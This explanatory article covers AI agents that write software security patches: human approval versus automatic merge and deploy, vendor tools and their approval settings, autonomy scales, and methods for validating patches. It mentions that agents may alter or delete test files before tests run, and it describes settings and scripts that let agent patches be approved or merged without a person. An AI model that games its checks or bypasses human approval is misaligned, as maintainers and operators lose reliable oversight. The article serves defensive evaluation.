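# Human approval or automatic application in AI systems that patch software vulnerabilities

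## What an AI patching system does, and where a person can intervene

An AI patching system uses a language model to repair security flaws in other software. It starts from a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. It writes a patch, a change to code or configuration meant to remove the vulnerability, and tests the result. Some systems then wait for a person to approve the patch. Others can apply it to the shared code or to running machines by themselves.

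Most current systems are built around an agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request to open a file, search the code or run a test. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. Fixed-rule tools automated parts of the patching process long before language models, and agents still rely on them heavily.

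### From a bad picture file to a fixed server

In an invented example, a photo-printing company lets customers upload pictures, and its web server makes thumbnails with an open-source image library that a few volunteers maintain. One picture format contains a palette, which gives the number of colours in the picture and then lists them at three bytes each. The library sets aside memory for 256 colours, or 768 bytes, then copies in as many colours as the file declares without checking that they fit. A file with 60,000 colours therefore writes about 179,000 bytes into memory that belongs to other parts of the program. This can crash the server or, worse, let the person who built the file run their own code on it.

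Someone has to find the vulnerability before an attacker does. One way is fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to the software under test until something breaks. Fuzzing works much better with a sanitizer, extra code that the compiler builds into the software so that an illegal memory access stops the run at once with an error report. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, a common one, roughly halves the program's speed. Neither technique needs a language model. OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, found an illegal memory read in the FreeType font library a few hours after the faulty change went in, according to Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016). The service notified the maintainer, he fixed the bug, and the service confirmed the fix, all in one day. So in 2016 software could already find a bug and confirm the fix, while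 a person wrote the patch.

Agents help find flaws that random inputs rarely trigger. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the seven finalist systems of a US government contest that ended in August 2025. As a baseline, they ran a standard fuzzer, without a language model, on the contest's planted flaws for up to six hours. It found 30 of 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs, partly because the Java flaws are often triggered only by a well-structured input, such as an XML document. A model can read the code, guess which length value the program doesn't check, and write a short script that builds an otherwise valid file with one false value. Five of the seven finalists used models to produce triggering inputs in roughly this way, alongside fuzzing.

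The triggering file is a proof of concept (PoC): an input or script that sets off a vulnerability and so shows that it is real. (The contest's term was "proof of vulnerability".) For the image library, the PoC is a picture with 60,000 colours in its palette. Maintainers value PoCs highly. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide from two open-source foundations, estimate that a developer needs one to eight hours to evaluate a vulnerability report. They ask reporters to include a PoC, a proposed patch and test cases, and to send the PoC privately, because it is just as useful to an attacker.

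The system next searches for the root cause, the defect that makes the vulnerability possible, as opposed to the place where the program crashes. The sanitizer's report points to a general-purpose copying function. The code for opening still pictures called the palette reader, which called that function, and the defect is in the palette reader. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common shortcut, which is to extract the functions named in the crash report and show them to the model. The paper notes that this fails when the fault comes from shared data outside the chain of calls. An agent can keep looking. Here it might search for everything else that calls the palette reader and find that the code for animated pictures also calls it, once per frame. Four of the seven contest finalists used one component to find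 the root cause and another to write the patch.

To write the patch, the model typically gets the crash report, the relevant functions, the earlier change that introduced the flaw if anyone knows it, and an instruction to alter as little as possible. A good patch for the palette reader is one line long:

```c
count = read_number(file);
if (count > 256) return BAD_PALETTE;   /* the patch */
copy(palette, file, count * 3);
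```

The system then tests the patch in an isolated copy of the project. Xu and colleagues count a patch as valid if the code compiles, the PoC no longer triggers the flaw, and the project's test suite passes. A test suite is a set of small programs that each check whether some existing behaviour still works. If any of these checks fails, the system gives the failed patch and the error log back to the model and tries again.

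If the model had put its check in the still-picture code, the PoC would have stopped working and every test might have passed, but animated pictures would have remained open to attack. If it had written `>= 256`, the hole would have closed, but the library would have rejected legitimate pictures with a full palette, and no test would have caught this unless it included such a picture. Either would be a semantically incorrect patch, one that passes the automated checks but leaves the flaw in place or changes what the program should do. The second is also a regression, because it breaks something that worked before. Zhang and colleagues found patches of this kind when two reviewers read the ones that had passed the automated checks.

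So far the system has changed only the isolated copy. It now opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch of a project into another. The pull request shows the changed lines, the results of the automatic checks, and any discussion. A maintainer reads it, perhaps asks about animated pictures, and merges it, which makes the change part of the shared code. The maintainers then release a new version and publish the flaw under a CVE number, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* describes as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability. Everyone who uses the library can now tell whether they are affected.

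The printing company's server is still vulnerable at this point and stays so until the company deploys the new version. The time from when attackers could exploit the flaw until the fix is running is called the exposure window. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), guidance from the US standards agency, divides deployment into several steps. Staff or their tools obtain the update, confirm that it is authentic, test it, install it, restart whatever needs restarting, check that the fix has taken effect, and keep watching in case someone restores the old version from a backup. A careful operator begins with a canary rollout, deploying to a small share of machines and watching them before going further. The operator also keeps a rollback ready, a way to return the system to its state before the change.

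### The powers to write, merge and deploy

Discussions of "automatic patching" tend to treat writing, merging and deploying a patch as a single power. In the story above, the system wrote the patch, the volunteers had the power to merge it, and the company had the power to deploy it, which neither the volunteers nor their tools could do on its behalf. If the company had written the image code itself, it would have held all three powers and could have automated any of them.

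A system can have one of these powers without the others. An agent that can only open pull requests has the first, and a service that installs updates overnight has the third without the first. The effect of merging depends on how the code is released. In a library, a merged change reaches nobody until the next release, so a bad merge may be easy to undo. But many companies set up their own code so that every merge goes straight to the live servers. Anyone who approves a pull request there is also approving a deployment, whether or not they realise it. An organisation can add a second check between merging and deployment. For example, the feature described in GitHub's *Deployments and environments* makes a deployment job wait for one approval from a list of up to six people or teams.

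How an organisation distributes these powers determines which of four modes it is using.

| Mode | Who writes the patch | Who decides that it takes effect | When a person sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The system suggests one; a person does the rest | A person | Before any change |
| Approval | The system, complete and tested | A person, for each change | Before any change |
| Bounded autonomous | The system | The system, for listed kinds of change and within set limits | Afterwards, for the listed kinds |
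| Autonomous | The system | The system, for any patch that passes its own checks | Afterwards, if at all |

The most important division in the table is in the middle. Above it, a wrong patch wastes somebody's time. The rows below it involve enforcement, meaning that the system's decision takes effect on code or on running machines without a person's prior consent, so a wrong patch can disrupt whatever the software was doing, at least until someone notices.

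Whether a system runs in approval or automatic mode depends on what it can do, whatever the policy document calls it. If the agent's own account counts as an approving reviewer, a system that is supposed to need approval can approve its own patches. The mode can also differ from one action to another. A company might let an agent merge small fixes into a development branch without approval but require a named engineer to approve every deployment.

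### Repairing code and installing updates

"Patching" has an older and more common meaning in corporate IT, which causes much confusion. Souppaya and Scarfone define patching as applying a change to software that is already installed. The supplier has written the fix, and the operator installs it without writing any code.

Much of what vendors sell as "autonomous patching" is this second activity. Ivanti's *Autonomous Patch Management* describes a product that installs updates for Windows, macOS, Linux and more than 1,000 applications without manual work. Microsoft's *What is Windows Autopatch?* describes a service that sends Microsoft's own updates to successive groups of machines. SiliconANGLE's *Action1 expands enterprise capabilities with advanced autonomous patching and analytics* (2025) also describes a phased rollout of updates. These products can deploy updates, but none is described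 as repairing a customer's source code.

When the printing company installs the library's new version, the maintainers have reviewed the fix and other users are probably running it already. The main uncertainty is whether the new version breaks something on this particular server. When an agent writes a patch for the company's own code, nobody has run that patch anywhere, and it may not even fix the flaw. A good record of installing updates automatically is therefore weak evidence about how well agents write patches. The speed figures that accompany these products are limited in the same way. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a Gartner estimate, cited by the vendor Fleet, that autonomous tools for managing company devices can cut patch cycles from 55–94 days to 6–13. That saving is in installing updates, so it doesn't show how quickly anyone can safely repair code.

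Changing the configuration falls between the two. The company could protect itself on the first day, before any new version exists, by switching off the palette format on its server. Souppaya and Scarfone list disabling a vulnerable feature among the ordinary ways to reduce risk. An agent could switch the format off in seconds, and the change is easy to reverse, but customers who upload such pictures would see an error while it is off.

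### Two contests without people

In competitions, machines have found and patched vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. According to DARPA's *CGC*, seven teams' machines spent nearly twelve hours finding and patching flaws in software the organisers had prepared, and looking for weaknesses in their opponents, on a network with no outside connection. DARPA (2016) confirmed Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, as the winner. The machines worked on compiled programs with fuzzing and related techniques. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, gave its teams language models and the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, into which the organisers had planted flaws. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems ran for about 143 hours with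 no human intervention, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and supplied 11 patches for flaws of that kind. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and a task cost about $152.

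Other percentages for the same final still circulate because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. Xu and colleagues use the old count, which gives 77% found and 61% patched; the corrected shares are 86% and 68%. DARPA's text describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it is 43 patched flaws out of all 63. As a share of the 54 identified, the 43 would be 80%.

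The 2016 and 2025 contests gave their systems different powers. In 2016 the systems wrote and deployed patches in a closed arena, where a bad patch lost points. In 2025 they wrote and tested patches and sent them to a scoring server. No patch went into a project's real code, and the 18 real flaws went to the maintainers through the usual private disclosure. The 2025 scoring was deliberately lenient about mistakes, to encourage experiment. A system whose submissions were only 50% accurate lost about 6% of its score on a task, but no company would accept that accuracy on a live server. Barring teams from intervening also hurt competitors. Zhang and colleagues found that the second- and third-place systems went silent partway through, and that the winner built most of its lead after that.

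AIxCC's entrants used models available by mid-2025, so its totals probably understate what a system can do at the end of 2026. They are good evidence that a machine can find a flaw and produce a tested patch without human help. Anyone who gives such a system access to real code or real servers still has to decide which changes need a person's approval first.

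## What current tools may do without asking

According to their makers, the main commercial products that write security patches do not merge them. A person decides what to do with each finished change, so most of these products work in approval mode. Before that point, some edit files and run commands without asking, some start work as soon as a scanner reports a flaw, and several have settings that remove some approvals. Products that apply changes without prior approval mostly install updates that someone else wrote.

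The table follows the makers' own documentation, so it records what they promise and not what an outside tester found.

| Tool | What it changes | What it tests | Who approves | Setting that removes the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender (Google) | Files in a developer's working copy | The build, the project's tests, the PoC again, and a model's comparison of old and new code | A developer, at each file change and before the commit | Yes for file changes; for the commit, it depends on the customer's pipeline |
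| Codex Security (OpenAI) | Nothing, until a person applies the patch or turns it into a pull request | Whether it can reproduce the flaw; the plugin also tests the patch | The team's reviewers | The plugin can scan and fix unattended; merging stays with normal review |
| Claude Security (Anthropic) | A separate branch | Each finding, and later whether the merged fix closed it | A person, for every patch | None, according to Anthropic |
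| Agentic autofix (GitHub) | A draft pull request | The scan that raised the alert, run again | A person reviews and merges | None for the merge |
| Hacktron | A pull request | Whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, the project's tests, new tests for the fix | The team | None, according to Hacktron |
| Dependabot (GitHub) | A pull request that raises a library's version number | Whatever checks the repository runs | A maintainer | Yes, a short script can approve and merge |
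| TruRisk Eliminate (Qualys) | Programs installed on running machines | Reports of breakage from other installations | An administrator, once, when setting up the job | Yes, in "zero-touch" jobs |

### CodeMender, from scan to commit

CodeMender's agent does its reasoning on Google's servers and uses a small program on the developer's machine, or in the customer's build pipeline, to read files and run commands. Google opened it to customers on 21 July 2026 (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*). The agent first scans the code for flaws such as memory corruption and injection, in which the program runs an attacker's input as if it were a command. It then writes a proof-of-concept exploit and runs it in an isolated sandbox that the customer manages. Google claims that this step removes false positives, but the announcement gives no false-positive rate.

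Next the agent writes a patch. According to Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs*, the program applies it to a copy of the source, compiles the copy, runs the project's tests, and runs the exploit again to confirm that it now fails. A language model also compares the code before and after the change to check for behaviour that the patch altered by accident. If it flags a difference, the agent revises the patch.

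In the photo-printing example, the judge might catch the patch that used `>= 256`, which rejected legitimate pictures with a full palette. The judge would probably be less useful against the patch that protected still pictures but left animated ones vulnerable, because that patch changes nothing a legitimate user would notice.

By default, the program asks before every file change and every shell command. Google Cloud's *Install and configure the CLI* also explains how to turn these prompts off. Setting `human_confirmation` to false removes both kinds of prompt, setting `confirm_writes` to false removes only the file prompts, and a `-y` flag approves everything for a single run. Google advises customers to turn off the file prompts only in disposable sandboxes or automated pipelines. The program's built-in sandbox is off by default, though someone who had read only the announcement could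 easily assume it was on. Until the customer turns it on, the agent runs its builds and exploits directly on the host machine.

According to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*, CodeMender doesn't apply patches to the version control system, and developers commit a change only after reviewing it by hand. Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* repeats Google's claim. The claim fairly describes a developer using the agent interactively, but Google also offers CodeMender as a headless agent that runs in a pipeline with nobody watching. A script there can run the fix with the prompts off, stage the result with CodeMender's own command, and commit it with an ordinary Git command. Whoever writes the script chooses whether anybody reads the patch, unless the shared repository requires a person to review each change before it merges.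 Audit logs would let the customer check afterwards, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* lists them among the features Google still planned to add.

The quality of the checks also depends on which models the customer can use. Google's strongest general models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, can block requests to write or verify exploits. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, CodeMender then retries with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model, or with the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash if the customer has no access to the security model. Google recommends a security model for the exploit stage, so two customers with the same settings may get checks of different strength. Google doesn't publish formal evaluations for each programming language, so customers who want an error rate have to measure it on their own code.

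### CodeMender patches for open-source projects

Google tried CodeMender on open-source projects before offering it to customers. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 6 October 2025) reported that these projects had merged 72 of its security fixes in six months. The largest project had 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches the researchers or maintainers rejected, so the 72 fixes can't be used as a success rate. These fixes also reflect the combined work of the agent and its reviewers, using Gemini models that Google has since replaced.

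The team also used the agent for prevention. It added annotations to libwebp, a widely used image library, that make the compiler insert bounds checks around memory accesses. An attacker had earlier used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the victim doing anything. Popa and Flynn write that the annotations would have made that flaw unexploitable, along with most other overflows in the annotated code. When an agent rewrites code this way, there is often no particular flaw to exploit and so no PoC to rerun, and the reviewer has to rely on the tests and on reading the change.

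Google next connected CodeMender to its OSS-Fuzz service to patch memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects, as *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced on 29 July 2026. When the fuzzer finds such a flaw, the service sends CodeMender the crash details and the relevant code. The service then runs the same build, crash and regression checks on the patch in isolation and attaches the patch to the vulnerability report. Projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz receive patches by default unless they opt out. Google withholds patches from projects whose guidelines restrict AI-written code.

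Google engineers read the proposed patches first, which Kilian and Ingram describe as "a temporary measure during this beta phase". They give no end date and no error rate that would justify ending it. If Google withdraws its engineers, the patches will still be in approval mode, because the maintainers merge them. But the maintainer will then be the first person to read the patch, and Kilian and Ingram write that maintainers are overwhelmed with AI submissions. The service's record will also cover only a narrow kind of flaw. A fuzzer's crash comes with an input that reproduces it, which makes a failed fix easy to detect. Failed fixes are harder to detect for flaws such as missing permission checks, which usually cause no crash.

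### Codex Security, Claude Security and Hacktron

OpenAI sells a similar service called Codex Security, which was a research preview in late 2026. It connects to a customer's GitHub repositories and drafts a threat model, a description of where attackers could get in and which data matters. It then looks for flaws and tries to reproduce each one in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security*, the tool does not change code automatically. It proposes a patch, which the team can turn into a pull request. OpenAI advises customers to start with a few repositories and a dedicated group of reviewers. It also suggests running its code-reviewing model on the pull requests, so one OpenAI model would check another's work.

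The plugin version gives customers more choice over which steps need a person. OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* describes a process in which a person asks for a patch, reads it, applies it to a local copy, and then has Codex rerun the exploit and the tests. The same guide also shows how a single command in a build pipeline can scan a proposed change, write a fix for every flaw it finds and test the fixes, without a person choosing which flaws to work on. OpenAI tells customers to merge the results through their normal code review. Codex, the coding agent underneath the plugin, has its own permission settings, which include full access.

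Anthropic makes the most emphatic promise of human approval. Its Claude Security tool scans a company's code, has a model try to disprove each finding, and suggests a patch. Anthropic says "Nothing ships without your approval," and its *Claude Security* states that every patch requires human review. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a person clicks "Fix" on a finding to open Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. How much that agent may then do without asking presumably depends on how the customer has set it up. The scan runs on Anthropic's Mythos models, while the fix uses whichever models the customer's account allows, so the model that writes the patch may be weaker than the one that found the flaw.

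The two companies also differ over who marks a flaw as fixed. Claude checks open findings against new code and marks them fixed by itself, reopening them if it later finds the problem again. In OpenAI's plugin, a person has to close the finding and give a reason, even after a successful test. A team that works from the list of open findings will stop looking at a flaw once it leaves the list, so wrongly marking it fixed can hide a semantically incorrect patch.

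Anthropic's advice to people who build their own systems is similar to what it promises its customers. Its guide *Using LLMs to secure source code*, from May 2026, says the model may write the patch but "a human still needs to own it". The guide also reports that fixing lags far behind finding. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of 97 that had been patched. Human approval can't explain the whole gap, because maintainers also had to confirm and rank the reports before fixing anything.

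Hacktron, a smaller company, automates the start of the job more completely. An administrator writes a rule once, such as one to fix every new high-severity finding in certain repositories, and the agent then starts work on matching findings without anyone assigning them. It first tests whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. If the flaw isn't exploitable, the agent leaves the code alone and records why. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change that removes the root cause, runs the project's tests and adds new ones for the fix. It then opens a pull request. If the flaw came from a change that is still open, the agent names that change's author as reviewer. Hacktron says the agent pushes only to its own branch and never merges.

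This is a reasonable limit, though it lets the agent produce patches faster than people can read them. The rules can restrict patches by severity and repository, and a customer can cap the spending for each.

### GitHub, where the repository sets the rules

GitHub sells patching tools and also hosts the repositories in which other companies' agents open pull requests. Its older tool, Copilot Autofix, works in advisory mode. It suggests a single fix for an alert, and a person reviews and applies it. The newer tool is an agent, and GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes how it works. A developer assigns an alert to Copilot, which explores the code, writes a fix, reruns the scan and opens a draft pull request, typically after two to four minutes.

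The repeated scan is a weaker test than CodeMender's exploit. It uses CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for risky patterns without running the program, so a pass shows only that the pattern is gone. According to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, the agent reruns only a standard set of searches, so it can't confirm a fix for an alert raised by a customer's own search or GitHub's extended set. GitHub also doesn't guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from other companies' scanners.

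Copilot's agent can't mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it, according to GitHub. It can push only to its own branch or to the branch of a pull request where someone has called on it. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that the person who asked for the pull request can't approve it either, so a second person has to review it, but only in repositories that require an approval.

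Administrators can loosen two related approvals. By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so a person must press a button before the repository's workflows (scripts that run tests and other jobs) run on its changes. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this step (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Removing it doesn't merge any code, but the agent's code may then run with access to the repository's passwords and keys before anyone has read it. A second setting, off by default, lets Copilot's review feature approve pull requests and counts its approval toward the number the repository requires. Administrators can limit this to certain file paths. An organisation that turns it on should check whether it covers pull requests written by an agent.

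GitHub documents a way for its customers to apply Dependabot's updates without human approval. Dependabot keeps a project's outside libraries up to date by opening a pull request that raises the version number when a library has a new version. One of GitHub's sample workflows merges these pull requests automatically, but only if the update concerns a named library and is a "patch" release, the smallest of the three kinds of version change. This is bounded autonomous mode, and it takes about twenty lines of configuration.

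The sample script for approvals is looser. It approves every pull request from Dependabot, whatever the library or the size of the version jump. In a repository that requires one approval, the script's approval can meet that requirement. GitHub advises customers to turn on the rule that blocks a merge until the required tests pass. Without that rule, there is very little to check an update before it merges automatically.

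These scripts recognise a pull request by the account that opened it, so an organisation could write a similar one for a patch-writing agent's account. Copilot's pull requests would still need a person to take them out of draft status. Hacktron's promise that its agent never merges would remain true, because the customer's script would do the merging. Whether a patch can be merged without human approval therefore depends more on the repository's rules than on the vendor's description of its product.

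### Updates that install themselves

Dependabot changes source code. Automatic updates are already normal on running machines, and many web browsers update themselves. The security company Qualys lets administrators allow automatic updates program by program. Patel's *Manual Patching Can’t Outrun AI. Automated Remediation Can* describes a "zero-touch" job that an administrator sets up once for a given program, after which every new update for it installs without approval.

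Qualys recommends automatic patching for browsers and other standalone software, arguing that a faulty update there is unlikely to disrupt anything critical. The case is even stronger for browsers because they open untrusted pages all day. A delayed fix leaves them exposed to attack, while a bad update usually breaks only one program on one computer. This reasoning covers installing browser updates, not how developers repair the browser's code, for which Chrome has a separate pipeline.

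For other updates, Qualys offers a Patch Reliability Score, built from reports of how each patch has behaved on machines across the internet. A patch with no signs of breakage scores high, and Qualys tells customers to test a low-scoring patch before deploying it widely. This is a sensible use of other people's experience, but there may be little evidence in the first hours after a release, when a score would be most useful for an urgent fix. The score also doesn't show whether the patch fixes the vulnerability. No such score could exist for a patch that an agent wrote for one company's own code.

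Patel argues that customers must automate, and cites Microsoft's July 2026 monthly release, which fixed a record 622 vulnerabilities. Qualys has an interest in this argument because it sells the installer, but the number is still a good reason to stop approving browser updates by hand.

### Two scales of autonomy

Google calls CodeMender "autonomous" on the same page where it promises that a developer will approve every patch. A buyer can't learn much from the word, and researchers have proposed scales to replace it.

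Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a designer means an agent to work without its user, and sort agents by the role left to that user:

1. An operator directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads.
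4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or reaches an action that needs consent.
5. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. CodeMender's configuration file illustrates this, because it can turn approval prompts on or off without changing the model or the work it does. The developer is an approver who must consent to every file change when the prompts are on, but is close to being an observer during a run with them off. Feng and colleagues also warn that a bored approver may accept every change without checking it, which can make the fourth level (approver) as risky as the fifth (observer).

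The scale describes only the user who made the request, so it fits patching less well once the patch leaves the developer's machine. Google's pipeline requests an OSS-Fuzz patch, a volunteer merges it, and a company unknown to the volunteer deploys it. Each of them could be at a different level. The fifth level also lacks rollback, the most important control after a bad patch. Its off-switch stops the agent from applying the next patch but leaves the last one running.

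*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) adapts SAE J3016, the engineering standard that grades driving automation from 0 to 5, to security systems. It grades them by which of four tasks they can do by themselves: plan, scan, exploit and mitigate. At Level 2, a language model helps to plan and people do the rest. At Level 3, the system also scans and exploits. Level 4 adds mitigation, under human oversight, and a Level 5 system would do everything in all conditions without people. Mayoral-Vilches wrote that no system had yet reached Level 5. He works at the robotics company Alias Robotics, and his example of Level 4 is his own team's framework.

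This scale is useful for exposing exaggerated advertising. One of his cases is XBOW, an automated hacking system that its maker advertised as needing no human input, although the company's security team reviewed its reports before sending them to the companies concerned. By his rule, a system is not Level 5 if a person can veto its work at any point, which would exclude every patch-writing product in the table as its maker describes it.

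Merging and deployment have no columns of their own, though, and "mitigate" doesn't distinguish between them. Mayoral-Vilches defines the task as applying countermeasures, but his description of Level 4 has the system suggesting them, which for patching means opening a pull request rather than changing a server. His scale also ranks systems by how well they adapt to new situations, which he considers the difference between autonomy and automation. A script that merges Dependabot's updates follows a fixed rule and would rank near the bottom. CodeMender finds a flaw, attacks it and repairs it, and would rank near the top. Yet at their documented defaults, the script changes the shared code without asking, while CodeMender waits for a developer. A buyer who hears that a product is "Level 4" still has to find out whose account merges the patch and whether that merge goes straight to the live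 machines.

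## How a patch is checked before anyone relies on it

A person or script that merges a patch needs evidence that it works. The table lists eight ways to get that evidence, ordered only roughly from weakest to strongest because some test whether the flaw is gone and others test whether the program still works as intended.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass shows | What it lets through | Available for a new flaw? |
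|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The patched code and the project's build settings | The code compiles | Any mistake that compiles | Yes |
| PoC rerun | The PoC and a way to detect the attack | That one attack fails | Other routes to the flaw; deleted features | Yes, with a working PoC |
| Existing tests | The project's test suite | The behaviour those tests cover still works | Changes that no test covers | Yes, if the project has tests |
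| PoC variants | The PoC and a fuzzer or attacking agent | The search found no other way in | Attacks the search missed | Yes |
| Output comparison | Harmless inputs and a trusted version of the program | Both versions agree on those inputs | Differences on inputs nobody tried | Only against the vulnerable version |
| Maintainers' tests for the fix | Tests that came with the human fix | The patch matches the maintainers' intent where they tested it | Cases they didn't think of | No |
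| Model review | The change, its surrounding code and a description of the flaw | A model found no fault | Mistakes the model overlooks | Yes |
| Proof | A precise statement of what must hold | The statement holds for every input it covers | Anything the statement leaves out | Only if someone writes the statement |

### The build, the PoC and the existing tests

Many patching agents repeat the top three checks until all of them pass. The agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), for example, has up to 150 turns and stops at the first patch that passes.

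The model uses the same proof-of-concept attack (PoC) to write the patch and to check it, so the check can't distinguish a patch that blocks only that attack from one that removes the flaw. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "oracle-reuse problem", an oracle being whatever decides whether a test has passed.

A PoC can also stop working without the flaw being fixed, for example because the patch broke the build or the test machine timed out. As a precaution, *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes applying the patch and confirming that the PoC fails, then removing the patch and confirming that the PoC works again. Iranmanesh and colleagues also record timeouts and failed builds as a third result, "inconclusive", so that they don't count as successful repairs. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*,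 run each PoC ten times because some flaws depend on timing and don't appear on every run.

Le and colleagues point out that an agent may change or delete test files, deliberately or not, before the suite runs. A pipeline can guard against this by restoring the original files first, but a bad patch can still pass the tests.

### PHP: a patch that stops the crash and breaks the function

PHP's `range()` function returns a list of values between two ends, so `range(1, 4)` gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ends may be numbers or text, and callers may mix the two. Le and colleagues describe a bug in how the function handled mixed inputs. PHP represents each type of value by an internal number, and the function added the two type numbers together to guess whether both ends were text. In simplified form:

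```c
if (type(start) + type(end) < 2 * TEXT) goto numbers;
read_as_text(start, end);      /* crashes if either is not text */
```

For some mixed pairs the sum is too high, so the function reads a non-text value as text. Le and colleagues' proof of concept, `range(9.9, [])`, passes a number and an empty list.

The PHP developers replaced the sum with a direct test of each end. A more defensive patch leaves the sum alone and adds a guard just before the dangerous read:

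```c
/* developers' fix, replacing the sum */
if (!is_text(start) || !is_text(end)) goto numbers;

/* defensive patch, added after the sum */
if (!is_text(start) || !is_text(end)) return ERROR;
```

Both patches compile, stop the PoC and pass PHP's existing tests. But `range(9.9, '0')` is a legitimate call, and PHP should convert the `'0'` to a number and return a numeric list. The developers' fix does this, while the defensive patch returns an error, which makes it semantically incorrect. Le and colleagues could detect the difference because the developers had added a test that checks this call against the list it should return.

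A reviewer could easily approve the defensive patch because it is short, changes the code right where the crash happened, and refuses odd inputs, which looks like good security practice. The changed lines don't show that PHP accepts this particular odd input by design.

### mruby: a guard in the wrong place

Unlike the first example, the second leaves the flaw in place. mruby is a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and its virtual machine runs them. Both must agree on how a function call passes its arguments. The compiler puts each argument in its own slot if there are 14 or fewer, and packs them all into an array in a single slot if there are 15 or more.

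Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, trace the flaw known as CVE-2022-1276 to one kind of assignment in which two extra values count towards the total. The compiler should therefore start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, but one line still used 14. Simplified:

```c
/* compiler */
if (has_keywords && n == 14) pack_into_array();   /* root cause: should be 13 */

/* virtual machine, when assigning to part of a string */
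if (count >= 15) args = unpack(slot[0]);          /* crash: slot[0] is no array */
```

The virtual machine sees 15 arguments, expects an array, and reads an ordinary value as if it were one. The sanitizer's report names only functions in the virtual machine, because the compiler had finished its work long before the crash. mruby's developers corrected the compiler. An agent put a guard at the crash site instead:

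```c
if (count >= 15 && is_array(slot[0])) args = unpack(slot[0]);
```

This stops the PoC, but the compiler still passes the arguments wrongly. Other routines in the virtual machine make the same assumption without any guard, so a similar assignment to part of an array still causes an illegal read. The guard also misses the case where the first argument is a real array. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as though it were the whole argument list, and the program continues with the wrong arguments and reports no error.

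### Attacking the patched program

A variant of the proof of concept (PoC) could expose mruby's unguarded routines. Shen and colleagues generate variants by fuzzing the vulnerable program twice, for ten minutes each time. One fuzzer starts from the PoC and follows the same path through the code before branching off, while the other explores the program generally. For the median flaw, the fuzzer that started from the PoC found 33 new crashing inputs and the general one found 4. Buyers of tools that advertise "post-patch fuzzing" therefore have reason to ask which kind of fuzzing the tool does.

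Shen and colleagues then keep only the inputs that crash the vulnerable program but not a correctly fixed one, so every remaining input triggers the flaw in question. A tool patching a new flaw has no fixed version to filter with, so a crash that remains after patching might come from an unrelated bug. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) found such cases in the Linux kernel, where a patch removed the original crash but the same PoC then triggered a different, older bug. An automatic check would reject that patch, perhaps wrongly.

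Fuzzing with a sanitizer also helps little with flaws that don't crash anything. Iranmanesh and colleagues cite plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An attacker could name a file `../escape.txt` inside an archive and make the library write it outside the target folder. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that the file's full path starts with the target folder's path. For the folder `/tmp/x/target`, this blocks `/tmp/x/escape.txt` but accepts `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which starts with the same characters even though it is in a different folder. The maintainers closed this gap more than nine years later by adding a path separator to the comparison.

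To find ways around a patch, Iranmanesh and colleagues set two agents against each other. One writes a proof-of-concept exploit, and the other patches the program until the exploit fails. The attacking agent then looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program, and the final patch must block every attack that works. On 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs, the attacker found another working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had stopped its original one.

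I would trust a patch more after an attacker has tried to break it than after a rerun of the proof-of-concept exploit, but a failed attack shows only that the attacker found nothing with that particular search and budget.

### Comparing the patched program with a trusted version

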